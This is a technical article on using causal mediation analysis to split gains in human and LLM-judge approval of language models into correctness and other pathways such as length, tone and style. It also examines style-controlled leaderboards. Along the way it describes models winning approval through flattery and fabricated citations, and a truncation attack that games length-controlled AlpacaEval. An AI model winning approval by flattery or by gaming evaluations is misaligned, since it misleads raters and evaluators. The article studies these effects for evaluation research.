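| | Old model's correctness (50%) | New model's correctness (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's approval rates (80% and 40%) | 60% | 64% |
| New model's approval rates (90% and 60%) | 75% | 78% |

The top-left cell is the old model and the bottom-right cell is the new one. The other two cells are hybrids of the two models, with averages of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

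Changing correctness first raises approval from 60% to 64%, and changing everything else then raises it to 78%, so correctness contributes 4 points and the rest of the response contributes 14. In the opposite order, approval rises from 60% to 75% and then to 78%, so correctness contributes 3 points and the rest 15. Correctness therefore accounts for 4/18 (22%) of the gain using the old model's approval rates and 3/18 (17%) using the new model's.

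The two answers differ because a correct answer is worth less under the new model. Raters approved the old model's correct answers 40 points more often than its wrong ones, but for the new model the gap is only 30 points. Turning 10% of the answers from wrong to correct therefore adds 4 points at the old rates and 3 at the new ones. The missing point is an interaction between the change of model and correctness:

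```
[ (90 − 60) − (80 − 40) ] × 0.10 = −10 × 0.10 = −1 point
```

The −10 is also the tracking score from the discussion of truth as a criterion, since approval rose by 10 points on correct answers and 20 on wrong ones. This unequal rise makes raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it also makes the quality share ambiguous. If approval had risen equally on both kinds of answer, both orders would have given the same share.

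Different authors use the same name for different quantities in this calculation, so it helps to check which version a study reports. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* gives all four separate names. The 15 points are the "pure" natural direct effect and the 14 are the "total" natural direct effect, while the pure natural indirect effect is 4 points and the total one is 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to 18 only when one is pure and the other is total. The two pure effects add up to 19 because that sum leaves out the interaction.

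*A First Course in Causal Inference* defines the indirect effect as the 3-point version because that version and the usual direct effect add up to the total. Pearl objects that this makes the sum right by definition. He thinks both effects should describe the same change, from old to new, starting from the same baseline. This makes the indirect effect 4 points, and he accepts that his two effects don't always add up to the total.

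Pearl also distinguishes between a mediator that is sufficient for an effect and one that is necessary for it, which helps explain the two numbers. Improving correctness alone would have been sufficient for a gain of 4 points, but without that improvement, the new model would have lost only 3 of its 18 points. An honest summary would give both numbers.

The disagreement is small here, but it can be as large as the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither works alone, so Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. Something similar could happen with mathematical proofs if raters approved only those that were both correct and fully written out. Suppose the old model's proofs are all wrong and only sketched, and the new model's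 are all correct and fully written out. Approval rises from 0% to 100%. Correctness contributes none of that gain when calculated with the old model's approval rates and all of it when calculated with the new model's.

### What the direct effect contains

The 14 or 15 points that bypass correctness come from everything else about the new model's responses that affects approval. This includes clearer explanations as well as fabricated citations and flattery, so the figure is not a measure of manipulation.

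The formula splits the direct effect between correct and wrong answers. Of the 15 points, correct answers contribute 0.5 × 10 = 5 and wrong answers 0.5 × 20 = 10. Weighting by the new model's mix of answers instead gives a direct effect of 14 points, with 0.6 × 10 = 6 from correct answers and 0.4 × 20 = 8 from wrong ones.

Suppose raters used to reject some of the old model's correct answers because they couldn't follow the reasoning, and the new model's clearer steps account for the entire rise in approval of correct answers. Most people would call that gain legitimate. Adding it to the indirect effect through correctness gives 3 + 5 = 8 or 4 + 6 = 10 legitimate points, which is 44% or 56% of the total. Treating the whole direct effect as manipulation would put the legitimate share at 17% or 22%.

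Even the 8 to 10 points gained on wrong answers may not all come from manipulation. Binary marking counts an answer with a small slip in the last line the same as one that is wrong throughout. If the new model's mistakes are smaller, or its answers flag uncertainty, raters may have good reason to reject fewer of its wrong answers. A finer measure of task quality would then move some of this gain into the indirect effect.

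The indirect effect may not be wholly legitimate either. If fabricated citations appeared mainly on correct answers, the indirect effect calculated with the new model's approval rates would rise, as the tracking score would, and some of the approval won by the citations would be counted as approval for correctness.

Measuring correctness alone therefore can't separate legitimate from manipulative approval. That also requires measuring other mediators, such as clarity and flattery, and their effects are harder to estimate when they influence one another.

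### When percentages mislead

The usual summary of a mediation analysis is the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. The 17% and 22% above are examples. This ratio can be read as a share of the total effect only if the direct and indirect effects have the same sign.

In another invented pair of models, correct answers fall from 60% to 50%, while approval rises from 80% to 85% for correct answers and from 40% to 55% for wrong ones. Average approval rises from 64% to 70%. At the old model's approval rates, the loss of accuracy lowers approval by 4 points and the other changes raise it by 10. The proportion mediated by correctness is therefore −4/6, or −67%, and the other changes account for 167% of the gain. At the new model's rates, the figures are −50% and 150%. The result is easy to understand in points, because they show that the model lost approval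 by becoming less accurate but gained more from the other changes. Naveed and Fain's less accurate but better-liked personas suggest that this combination is plausible.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a new model's greater accuracy raises approval by 5 points and its blunter tone lowers it by 5, approval doesn't change and the proportion due to accuracy is undefined. If the tone lowers approval by 4.5 points instead, the total effect is 0.5 points and the proportion is 1,000%. If it lowers approval by 5.5 points, the proportion is −1,000%. Ordinary sampling error could move the estimate from 1,000% to −1,000% without any important change in the models.

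Published estimates of the proportion mediated can exceed 100%. *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* reports that one brain network mediated 119% of the effect of age on sociability, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 428%. The direct and indirect effects had opposite signs, and the direct effect was not significant. The review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* found that over a third of the studies it covered reported a proportion mediated. Of these, 21 had fewer than 500 participants, a sample size at which the measure was unstable in earlier simulations. The statistical package *manymome* computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign, which is a sensible default.

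The choice of scale matters too, as *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to Treat* (2025) points out. Reward models work in log-odds instead of percentage points. Converting the four averages in the worked example to log-odds changes the quality shares from 22% and 17% to 20% and 19% and almost eliminates the interaction, although the ratings are the same.

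The proportion mediated can also be large when the gain is trivial. If approval rises by half a point and correctness accounts for all of it, the proportion mediated is 100%, but the improvement is much smaller than the 3 or 4 points in the worked example. Reporting the effects in points, with confidence intervals, avoids most of these problems.

### Choosing an effect

To explain a gain that has already happened, an evaluator needs natural effects, because they divide up the total. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that controlled direct effects don't do this. For the original pair of models, the evaluator could report that correctness contributed 3 to 4 of the 18 points and that the analysis did not classify the remaining 14 to 15.

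A trainer deciding what to build next also needs natural effects, but which one depends on the planned change. *Direct and Indirect Effects* gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. A manufacturer considering removing the side effect wants to know whether the drug would still work if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The manufacturer needs the natural direct effect because aspirin use varies between patients, so no single fixed dose represents it.

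A trainer who kept the new model's accuracy but restored the old model's way of writing would expect 64% approval, a gain of 4 points. A trainer who skipped the work on accuracy and kept everything else would expect 75%. Skipping that work would lower approval by only 3 points, so a developer who cares only about ratings has little reason to do the work.

Some epidemiologists doubt that natural effects are much use for policy. Naimi and colleagues (2014) say these effects are hard to interpret, partly because their policy meaning is ambiguous and partly because they rely on outcomes from two incompatible worlds. Pearl replies that many real decisions disable a causal path without fixing any variable, as when an employer stops asking applicants about their sex. His reply works better for trainers, who can try to change one aspect of a model's behaviour while preserving another, than for regulators,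 who could hardly write a rule about how correct each answer would have been if an earlier model had written it.

A regulator is more likely to ask whether a new model makes people more willing to accept wrong answers. The controlled direct effect for wrong answers measures this, and it is 20 points in the worked example. In principle, a regulator could test it experimentally, for example by having both models write up the same wrong answers and randomly assigning raters to one version or the other.

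Controlled effects may also carry over better to new settings. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots, so its total effect depends on how likely its users would otherwise be to become pregnant, but its direct effect on the blood doesn't. Question difficulty similarly changes the total effect for language models. On an easier set of questions, where correct answers rise from 80% to 90% and raters treat correct and wrong answers as before, the total effect falls from 18 points to 15 and the natural direct effect from 15 to 12, but the controlled direct effect for wrong answers is still 20 points.

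## Path-specific effects when pathways share variables

When an evaluator measures several mediators that influence one another, the quantity to estimate is a path-specific effect, the part of the total effect that passes through a chosen set of pathways. This effect is easy to define for any set, but for some sets no ordinary experiment can measure it.

### Switching off part of the diagram

Suppose an evaluator records correctness (Q) and how confident the tone is (T). The model affects both. Correctness also affects tone, because a model that has found the right answer may hedge less. The change of model can then reach approval by four pathways:

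```
M → A              everything else about the response
M → Q → A          correctness alone
M → T → A          a change in tone that correctness did not cause
M → Q → T → A      the confidence that comes with being correct
```

Holding variables constant can't isolate a pathway along which correctness and tone both have to vary. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl deactivates paths instead of fixing variables. The evaluator marks the arrows on the chosen pathways. Marked arrows carry the new model's influence, while every other arrow carries the value its source would have had under the old model. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this altered system.

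Take the pathway M → T → A. The arrow from M to Q is unmarked, so correctness is Q(0), as under the old model. Tone responds to the new model but to the old correctness, which makes it T(1, Q(0)). Approval responds to that tone, with everything else as in the old model:

```
A( 0, Q(0), T(1, Q(0)) )
```

Here A(m, q, t) is the approval of a response that has correctness q and tone t but is otherwise written as model m would write it. Subtracting the old model's approval and averaging gives the path-specific effect, which is how much average approval would rise if the old model kept all its answers, right and wrong, and adopted only the new model's way of expressing confidence in them.

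The pathway M → Q → A gives a stranger expression:

```
A( 0, Q(1), T(0, Q(0)) )
```

Correctness now appears twice, taking the new model's value when determining approval and the old model's value when determining tone. On a prompt that only the new model gets right, this combination describes a correct answer written as hesitantly as a wrong one.

### The recanting witness

Pearl noticed in 2001 that data can't determine some path-specific effects even when every relevant variable is measurable, and he left it as an open problem to say which. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, solved it with a test that needs only the diagram. A variable is a recanting witness if

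1. a chosen path leads from the treatment to it,
2. a chosen path leads from it to the outcome, and
3. an excluded path also leads from it to the outcome.

A variable is called a recanting witness if it has to behave as if the new model were in use along one path and as if the old model were in use along another, like a witness who changes their story. If the diagram contains a recanting witness, experiments on the treatment and the mediators do not determine the path-specific effect. They do determine it if the diagram contains no recanting witness and no two variables share a hidden cause.

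Avin and colleagues illustrate the test with AZT, an AIDS drug that in their example can cause headaches and pneumonia. Patients take painkillers for the headaches and antibiotics for the pneumonia. Researchers can work out how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They can't work out the same effect for antibiotics from the data, because pneumonia affects survival both through antibiotics and directly, which makes it a recanting witness.

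They also proved that every computable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the treatment. An evaluator can therefore choose, for each arrow out of M, whether it carries the old model or the new one, but can't make any finer choice. With correctness and tone, the evaluator can estimate the effect through M → T → A and the combined effect of the two pathways through Q, but can't estimate those two separately.

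### Length, information and apparent effort

Response length illustrates why the calculation fails. Suppose two models differ only in the length of their responses. A longer response gives the rater more information (I). It also shows more signs of effort (S), which may impress the rater whether or not the extra text is useful.

```
            +---> I ---+
            |          v
  M ---> L -+          A
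            |          ^
            +---> S ---+
```

An evaluator who regards approval for information as legitimate and approval for apparent effort as manipulative wants the effect along M → L → I → A. This requires the average of A(I(L(1)), S(L(0))), the approval of a response that informs like the new model's and looks as laborious as the old model's. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the approval of a response that informs like one of length l and impresses like one of length l′. Experiments with padded and condensed responses could supply this, at least in principle.
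2. Find how often the new model writes length l on prompts where the old model writes length l′.
3. Multiply the two figures for each pair of lengths, and add up the results.

The second step is the obstacle, because an experiment that gives each prompt to only one model shows how often each model writes a long response, but not whether the models do so on the same prompts.

In an invented example, responses are either short or long, and experiments have established these approval rates:

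| | Looks like little effort | Looks like much effort |
|---|---|---|
| Little information | 40% | 60% |
| Much information | 70% | 75% |

Short responses fall in the top-left cell and long ones in the bottom-right. The old model writes long responses to 40% of prompts and the new model to 60%, so average approval rises from 54% to 61%, a gain of 7 points.

Suppose the new model writes at length wherever the old one did, and on another 20% of prompts. The hybrid response then has an average approval of 0.4 × 75% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 60%, so information contributes 6 points and apparent effort 1. If the new model instead writes at length exactly where the old one was brief, the average is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 70% = 66%, so information contributes 12 points and apparent effort −5. Each model's average length and approval are the same in both cases. The proof by Avin and colleagues similarly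 constructs two causal systems that agree in every possible experiment, but the hybrid outcome has a probability of 1 in one system and 5/6 in the other.

Adjusting for length in a regression doesn't help, because it would also block the pathway by which longer responses inform people. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) illustrates this dilemma with a job-search workshop that raises participants' confidence in their own abilities. That confidence helps them find work and also directly improves their mental health. An analyst who wants the workshop's effect on mental health through employment has to adjust for confidence, because it influences both employment and mental health. But this adjustment also blocks the part of the effect that runs from the workshop through confidence to employment.

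The pairing of lengths matters only because information and apparent effort interact. If the bottom-right cell were 90%, apparent effort would add 20 points no matter how informative the response was, and information would contribute 0.2 × 30 = 6 points under any pairing. The problem therefore disappears in the simple linear models that many applied researchers use, an exception that Avin and colleagues mention.

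The developer can get around this obstacle by running both models on every prompt and counting how often each pair of response lengths occurs, which gives the quantity missing from the second step. Models usually produce a different response each time, so the developer still has to decide which old response to pair with which new one. Sampling several responses from each model would show how much this choice matters.

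Even with paired runs, the evaluator must measure what raters learned and how much effort they perceived. Information and apparent effort may also share a hidden cause, such as the rater's interest in the topic. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a wider version of the criterion for such cases. Variables linked by hidden causes form a "district", and a district can be recanting even when no single variable in it is, because the excluded path enters through one variable and the chosen path through another.

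### Correctness and the tone that comes with it

Whether correctness is a recanting witness depends on what the evaluator wants to exclude. The old model in the earlier example won approval for 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Suppose it sounds confident on 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that approval depends on tone as follows:

| | Hedged | Confident |
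|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 85% |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 70% |

These rates reproduce the 80% and 40%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% still adds 4 points at the old model's approval rates, but some of that gain comes from the confidence that accompanies correct answers.

To exclude the tone route, the evaluator has to change correctness while keeping the tone that went with the old answer. This adds 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 points on a prompt that only the new model gets right, and subtracts 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 20 points on a prompt that only the old model gets right. The same rise in accuracy, from 50% to 60%, can therefore have different effects. If the new model fixes 10% of answers and breaks none, correctness alone contributes 3 points and the tone that follows from it contributes 1. If it fixes 15% and breaks 5%, correctness alone contributes 3.5 points. If it fixes 50%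 and breaks 40%, correctness alone contributes 7 points and the tone −3. Running both models on the same prompts would show which case applies.

An evaluator who defines manipulation as trickery may not need this calculation. Confidence that comes from being right is warranted, so both pathways through correctness can count as legitimate, and the evaluator can compute their combined effect of 4 points without knowing which answers changed. The evaluator needs to exclude only the change in tone that correctness did not cause. An evaluator who objects to any influence that raters don't notice would exclude both pathways through tone, which makes correctness a recanting witness. The choice of ethical criterion therefore affects which data the evaluator has to collect.

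### Evidence on why longer responses win

The closest empirical work on length is *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024). It divides a response's appeal into "information mass", which grows with length, and "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. The main judge was GPT-4, which compared responses to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that reports how often a model's responses beat a reference model's.

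Extra length alone did not help. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same GPT-4 response three times in a row, it won less than half its comparisons with the single copy. When they asked GPT-4 to fill responses with broad, unrelated details, those responses also lost clearly. But detailed responses beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. This suggests that the judge mostly rewarded content, although tripling a response is such obvious padding that the result is weak evidence about subtler kinds.

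Hu and colleagues measured information using conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much varied content a text contains given the prompt. This is also a weak proxy for what a rater learns, because new but irrelevant detail can raise it. In one of their cases, GPT-4 chose a very long answer to whether a tweet was offensive, while human raters preferred a shorter one.

They then controlled for length by comparing each response with a reference answer in the same 200-word band. They applied this to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, a method of training on preference data. The training made responses about 80 words longer on average.

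| Model size (parameters) | Gain in win rate, usual reference | Gain in win rate, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after matching, so most of it did not depend on writing more than the reference. The 1.4 or 1.5 points lost cannot be attributed to padding alone, because matching on length removes the advantage of extra information as well as that of apparent effort. The matched estimate resembles a controlled direct effect, with length as the mediator, more than a path-specific effect, but only roughly, because a longer response is also compared with a different reference.

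Human raters showed a similar pattern in a smaller part of the study. They preferred GPT-4's detailed responses to its usual ones 61.6% of the time, and to length-matched references 56.0% of the time. For concise responses, the figures were 10.8% and 29.6%. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested also scored detailed responses highest and concise ones lowest on average, so the preference for longer responses can enter training too. These results don't measure how much of the human preference came from raters learning more from the longer responses.

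### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest response to a recanting witness is to report the pathways that share it as one effect. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) mentions this option for medical studies, where researchers can treat the witness and the later mediator as joint mediators. This does little harm for correctness and tone if the evaluator accepts confidence that follows from being right. But it defeats the purpose for length, because the combined effect includes approval for both information and padding.

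Another option is to define the intervention on arrows. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) describes edge interventions, which can give each arrow leaving the treatment its own value. Their effects can always be determined from data if the diagram has no hidden common causes and its variables have independent sources of chance variation. But M has only one arrow into length, so an edge intervention can't separate the paths that share that arrow. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) makes the same point with an expanded diagram that splits the treatment into parts, one for each arrow. Interventions on the parts reproduce a path-specific effect only if there is no recanting witness. Editing a response's useful content and its bulk separately would create two treatments and so avoid the problem.

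Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, intervenes on arrows further along the causal graph. He compares his approach to audit studies, in which researchers send employers CVs with randomly chosen names, changing the information the employer receives but not the applicant. Applied to length, his method would let a response's real length determine the information it contains, while the length of a randomly drawn response would determine its apparent effort. Later work calls the random draw a "recanting twin". Because the draw doesn't depend on how the lengths of the two models' responses are paired, ordinary data are enough.

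An older method, more popular than the twin, replaces the mediator itself with a random draw. It can show an effect through length even if length changed nobody's approval. Suppose the new model writes more only on coding prompts, and raters care about length only in essays. If the evaluator hasn't recorded the type of prompt, random draws will give essays the longer lengths from coding prompts, and approval will appear to change because of length. The twin avoids this error, since Díaz proved that his measures are zero whenever the path affects nobody.

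But using the twin changes which effect is estimated. In the invented length example, the method attributes 4.8 of the 7 points to information (0.2 × [0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30]), while the original path-specific effect is between 6 and 12 points under every possible pairing. The method correctly shows that information mattered, but it would give the wrong answer to a developer who wants to know what would have happened to these particular responses.

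*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) uses two proxies for a hidden witness to recover the effect that bypasses it, but doesn't separate the paths that run through it. An evaluator without an answer key could in principle use this method to estimate the effect along M → T → A, with two imperfect indicators of correctness in place of Q.

Given an answer's true correctness, neither indicator may depend on tone, and one must also be unrelated to which model wrote the answer. An automatic grader that confident wording can sway would not qualify. Together, the indicators must also capture enough of the variation in correctness. For categorical variables, this means each indicator must have at least as many categories as the witness. Wu and colleagues still need an assumption about what would happen under both treatments at once, which no ordinary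 experiment can check.

An evaluator can also accept a range instead of a single value. In the length example, the data from separate prompts show that information contributed between 6 and 12 points. Information therefore raised approval, but the data don't show whether apparent effort raised or lowered it. If the evaluator also assumes that the new model never writes a short response where the old one wrote a long one, the range narrows to a single value of 6 points. Díaz cites earlier work that uses this kind of monotonicity assumption, and an evaluator could test it directly with paired runs.

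Relying only on the sign or ranking of the pathways can still mislead if the estimates come from recanting twins, because twin effects can differ from the original path-specific effects in both. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared the two methods in simulations where the effect along a path could help some individuals and harm others, with 320 combinations of parameters in each of several scenarios. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the methods ranked the pathways differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of cases. For the two tangled pathways, they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative in 8.1% to 36.7% of cases. The parameters did not come from real studies, so these figures don't show how often the methods would disagree in practice. Le and colleagues also derived limits on the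 size of the discrepancy for yes-or-no outcomes, which would suit approval votes.

Disagreements about ranking became more common as the witness's values under the two treatments became more negatively correlated. A developer could estimate this correlation for length from paired runs. Successive versions of a model probably tend to write long responses to the same kinds of prompts, which would make the twin more reliable than it was in the worst simulations.

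In *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, Ou, He and Nabi (2026) prefer to keep the original effects when the question is about pathways and the assumptions are defensible. They then vary some of the untestable assumptions and report how much the estimate changes. Their method covers repeated treatments with different mediators after each one. They applied it to smoking, body mass and blood pressure, but a long conversation has a similar structure, since the model acts at every turn and each reply changes what the user believes before the next. The method doesn't remove a recanting witness, so the evaluator must still choose pathways that avoid one.

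## What must be assumed, tested on style-adjusted leaderboards

Two public leaderboards rank models by how often their responses win comparisons, and adjust the results to remove approval gained through style. Both use regression to estimate which model would win if the responses matched in length or formatting. These adjustments are working estimates of direct effects, with style as the mediator. They rely on most of the assumptions needed to fully decompose an approval gain, so they show where those assumptions are likely to fail.

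### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues used, compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, favours long responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily exploit this preference. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

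They treat length as an undesirable mediator and ask what the win rate would be if each response were as long as the baseline's. To answer this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences between an evaluated model m and the baseline b on instruction x:

```
log-odds that m beats b  =    (θ_m − θ_b)                    model
                            + φ_m,b · tanh( ΔL / sd(ΔL) )    length
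                            + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x              instruction
```

The first term is the general advantage of one model over the other. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length, and the tanh function makes the effect level off, so that going from much longer to very much longer adds little. The third term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions:

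```
length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )
```

After this adjustment, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%, so the gap between them shrank from about 41 points to about 10. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07).

The higher correlation is good evidence that the adjusted benchmark predicts human approval better. It is much weaker evidence about task quality, because human voters may also reward length. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its users may focus on surface features. The correlation probably rose because the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than human voters did, and the adjustment removed the excess.

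The method also estimates a slightly different effect from the one its description suggests. Dubois and colleagues say it was inspired by methods for controlled direct effects, which fix a mediator at one value. But they ask what would happen if each of the model's responses were as long as the baseline's response to the same instruction. If the baseline is the old model, that is a natural direct effect, which needs an extra assumption.

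### Style and sentiment control at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. In 2024 the group that ran it added four measures of style to the regression, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

```
log-odds that A beats B  =  β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄
```

The β terms are the models' adjusted scores. The z terms compare the two responses' length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each z starts as the difference between the two responses' counts divided by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then standardised these values so that the coefficients could be compared.

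Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. A response one standard deviation longer on this measure would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. The largest of these corresponds to a win rate of about 51%.

The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
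|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro rose when the regression controlled for length, fell when it controlled for formatting, and did not move when it controlled for both. So even the direction of an adjustment can depend on which parts of style the analyst controls for.

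In 2025, Arena, as the site is now called, extended the method to emoji and sentiment. A language model labelled the tone of each response on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When Arena controlled for these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

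Style control has been the Arena leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's experiment, people voted on models that ten AI agents had trained. Using the same four style features as Arena, Huang and colleagues estimated coefficients for lists of 0.294 and 0.222 in two rounds of voting, compared with Arena's 0.031. Their coefficients for length were 0.169 and 0.394. The estimates are imprecise because the rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, but both intervals for lists lie entirely above Arena's value, so a style coefficient estimated from one group of voters may not suit another.

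### A mediator called a confounder

LMSYS describes length as a possible confounder but concedes that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a similar leaderboard, also lists length, formatting and loading time as "confounding factors". In causal analysis, a confounder is a cause of both the treatment and the outcome. If Arena had shown one model mainly to generous voters, their generosity would be a confounder, and adjusting for it would make the comparison fairer. Style is a mediator, because the model produces it and it then affects the vote.

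Adjusting for a confounder brings an estimate closer to the total effect, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of that effect. Like Hu and colleagues' matching on length, style control removes some of the approval won by useful content, such as extra steps of reasoning, but it keeps any approval won by flattery that the style features don't capture. The adjusted score therefore estimates how much people prefer a model when the measured style is equal, not the model's ability.

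*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rejects this kind of adjustment for the same reason. It examines a training stage that made responses about ten times shorter and also changed how often a detector found disclosures in them. The paper discards a regression that adjusted for length, because the training had caused the change in length.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tried to test whether style adjustment brings a ranking closer to task quality, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. But adjustment didn't bring the rankings closer to capability benchmarks. Across 38 models, the raw ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index,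 which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after controlling for formatting and to 0.64 after also controlling for length and language. These differences could be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the 38 models, so the evidence doesn't favour the raw ranking either.

### No unmeasured common cause

To read a length coefficient as the effect of length, an analyst has to assume that nothing outside the regression affects both a response's length and its chance of approval. Arena randomly selects which models a user sees, but this doesn't ensure that the assumption holds, because the length of each response still depends on the model that wrote it.

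As a counterexample, LMSYS points out that a model that works through a reasoning question step by step will write more and is also more likely to be right. The regression doesn't include correctness, so the length coefficient absorbs some of its effect. The adjustment then subtracts too much from the scores of models whose responses are long because they reason carefully.

Tone has the same problem. In Arena's data, very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh response. Following the instruction makes the response harsher and also wins the vote, so harshness gets credit for a win that came from following the instruction.

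A developer can also deliberately create a common cause of length and winning. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cuts responses down to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The quality of the original response then determines both the final length and the chance of winning. Every full-length response left in the data is good, so a simple regression predicts that the model would do well if all its responses were full length. The attack raised the win rate of a set of GPT-4 outputs from 3.7% on the ordinary measure to 25.9% on the length-controlled one. Dubois and colleagues reduced this to 12.2% by penalising large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length.

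The natural remedy is to measure the common cause, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) did using about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the analysis included these scores alongside 13 style features. Accuracy mattered most. All else equal, a response that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 about 73% of the time. But a response one standard deviation longer than an equally accurate rival won 60% of the time.

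This makes it unlikely that accuracy explains the whole preference for length. The longer response may still be more complete or useful in ways that a factual accuracy score misses, and errors in the scores would leave some of accuracy's effect in the length coefficient. No analysis of recorded votes can rule out another common cause of length and approval. Measuring correctness may not be enough to identify natural effects, because correctness affects both length and approval and so is a recanting witness for the effect through length.

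### Enough long and short responses

Positivity is the assumption that every value of the mediator the analysis compares occurs among otherwise similar cases. A length-controlled win rate needs responses from the model of about the baseline's length on each kind of prompt. If the model always writes twice as much as the baseline, the votes on its responses contain no information about how it would do at that length, and the regression has to extrapolate.

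D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, think this may have distorted one of their results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate a stronger model, and its responses became 1,883 characters longer on average. The trained model's length-controlled win rate seemed too high, given that its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, had risen only from 41.5 to 43.9. A model trained with another of their methods scored 49.1. They didn't establish that positivity had failed, but they point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it holds.

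The two leaderboards differ in how they correct for length when a model has no responses at some lengths. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, so there is little basis for correcting the score of a model that never writes briefly. Arena uses one coefficient for all models, so it can estimate the effect of length from models whose responses vary more. This makes the estimate more stable, but it only works if voters reward extra length equally whichever model wrote the response.

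Length and quality can vary together so closely that human votes hardly separate their effects. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for judging quality, the longer output was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. Raters chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but it was so rarely the shorter one that it was hard to tell from the votes whether they were rewarding quality or length.

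Positivity is the easiest assumption to check, because an evaluator can plot response lengths. Violations are also fairly easy to fix. When a model's ordinary responses don't cover the range of lengths, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting it for shorter or longer ones.

### A well-defined change to the text

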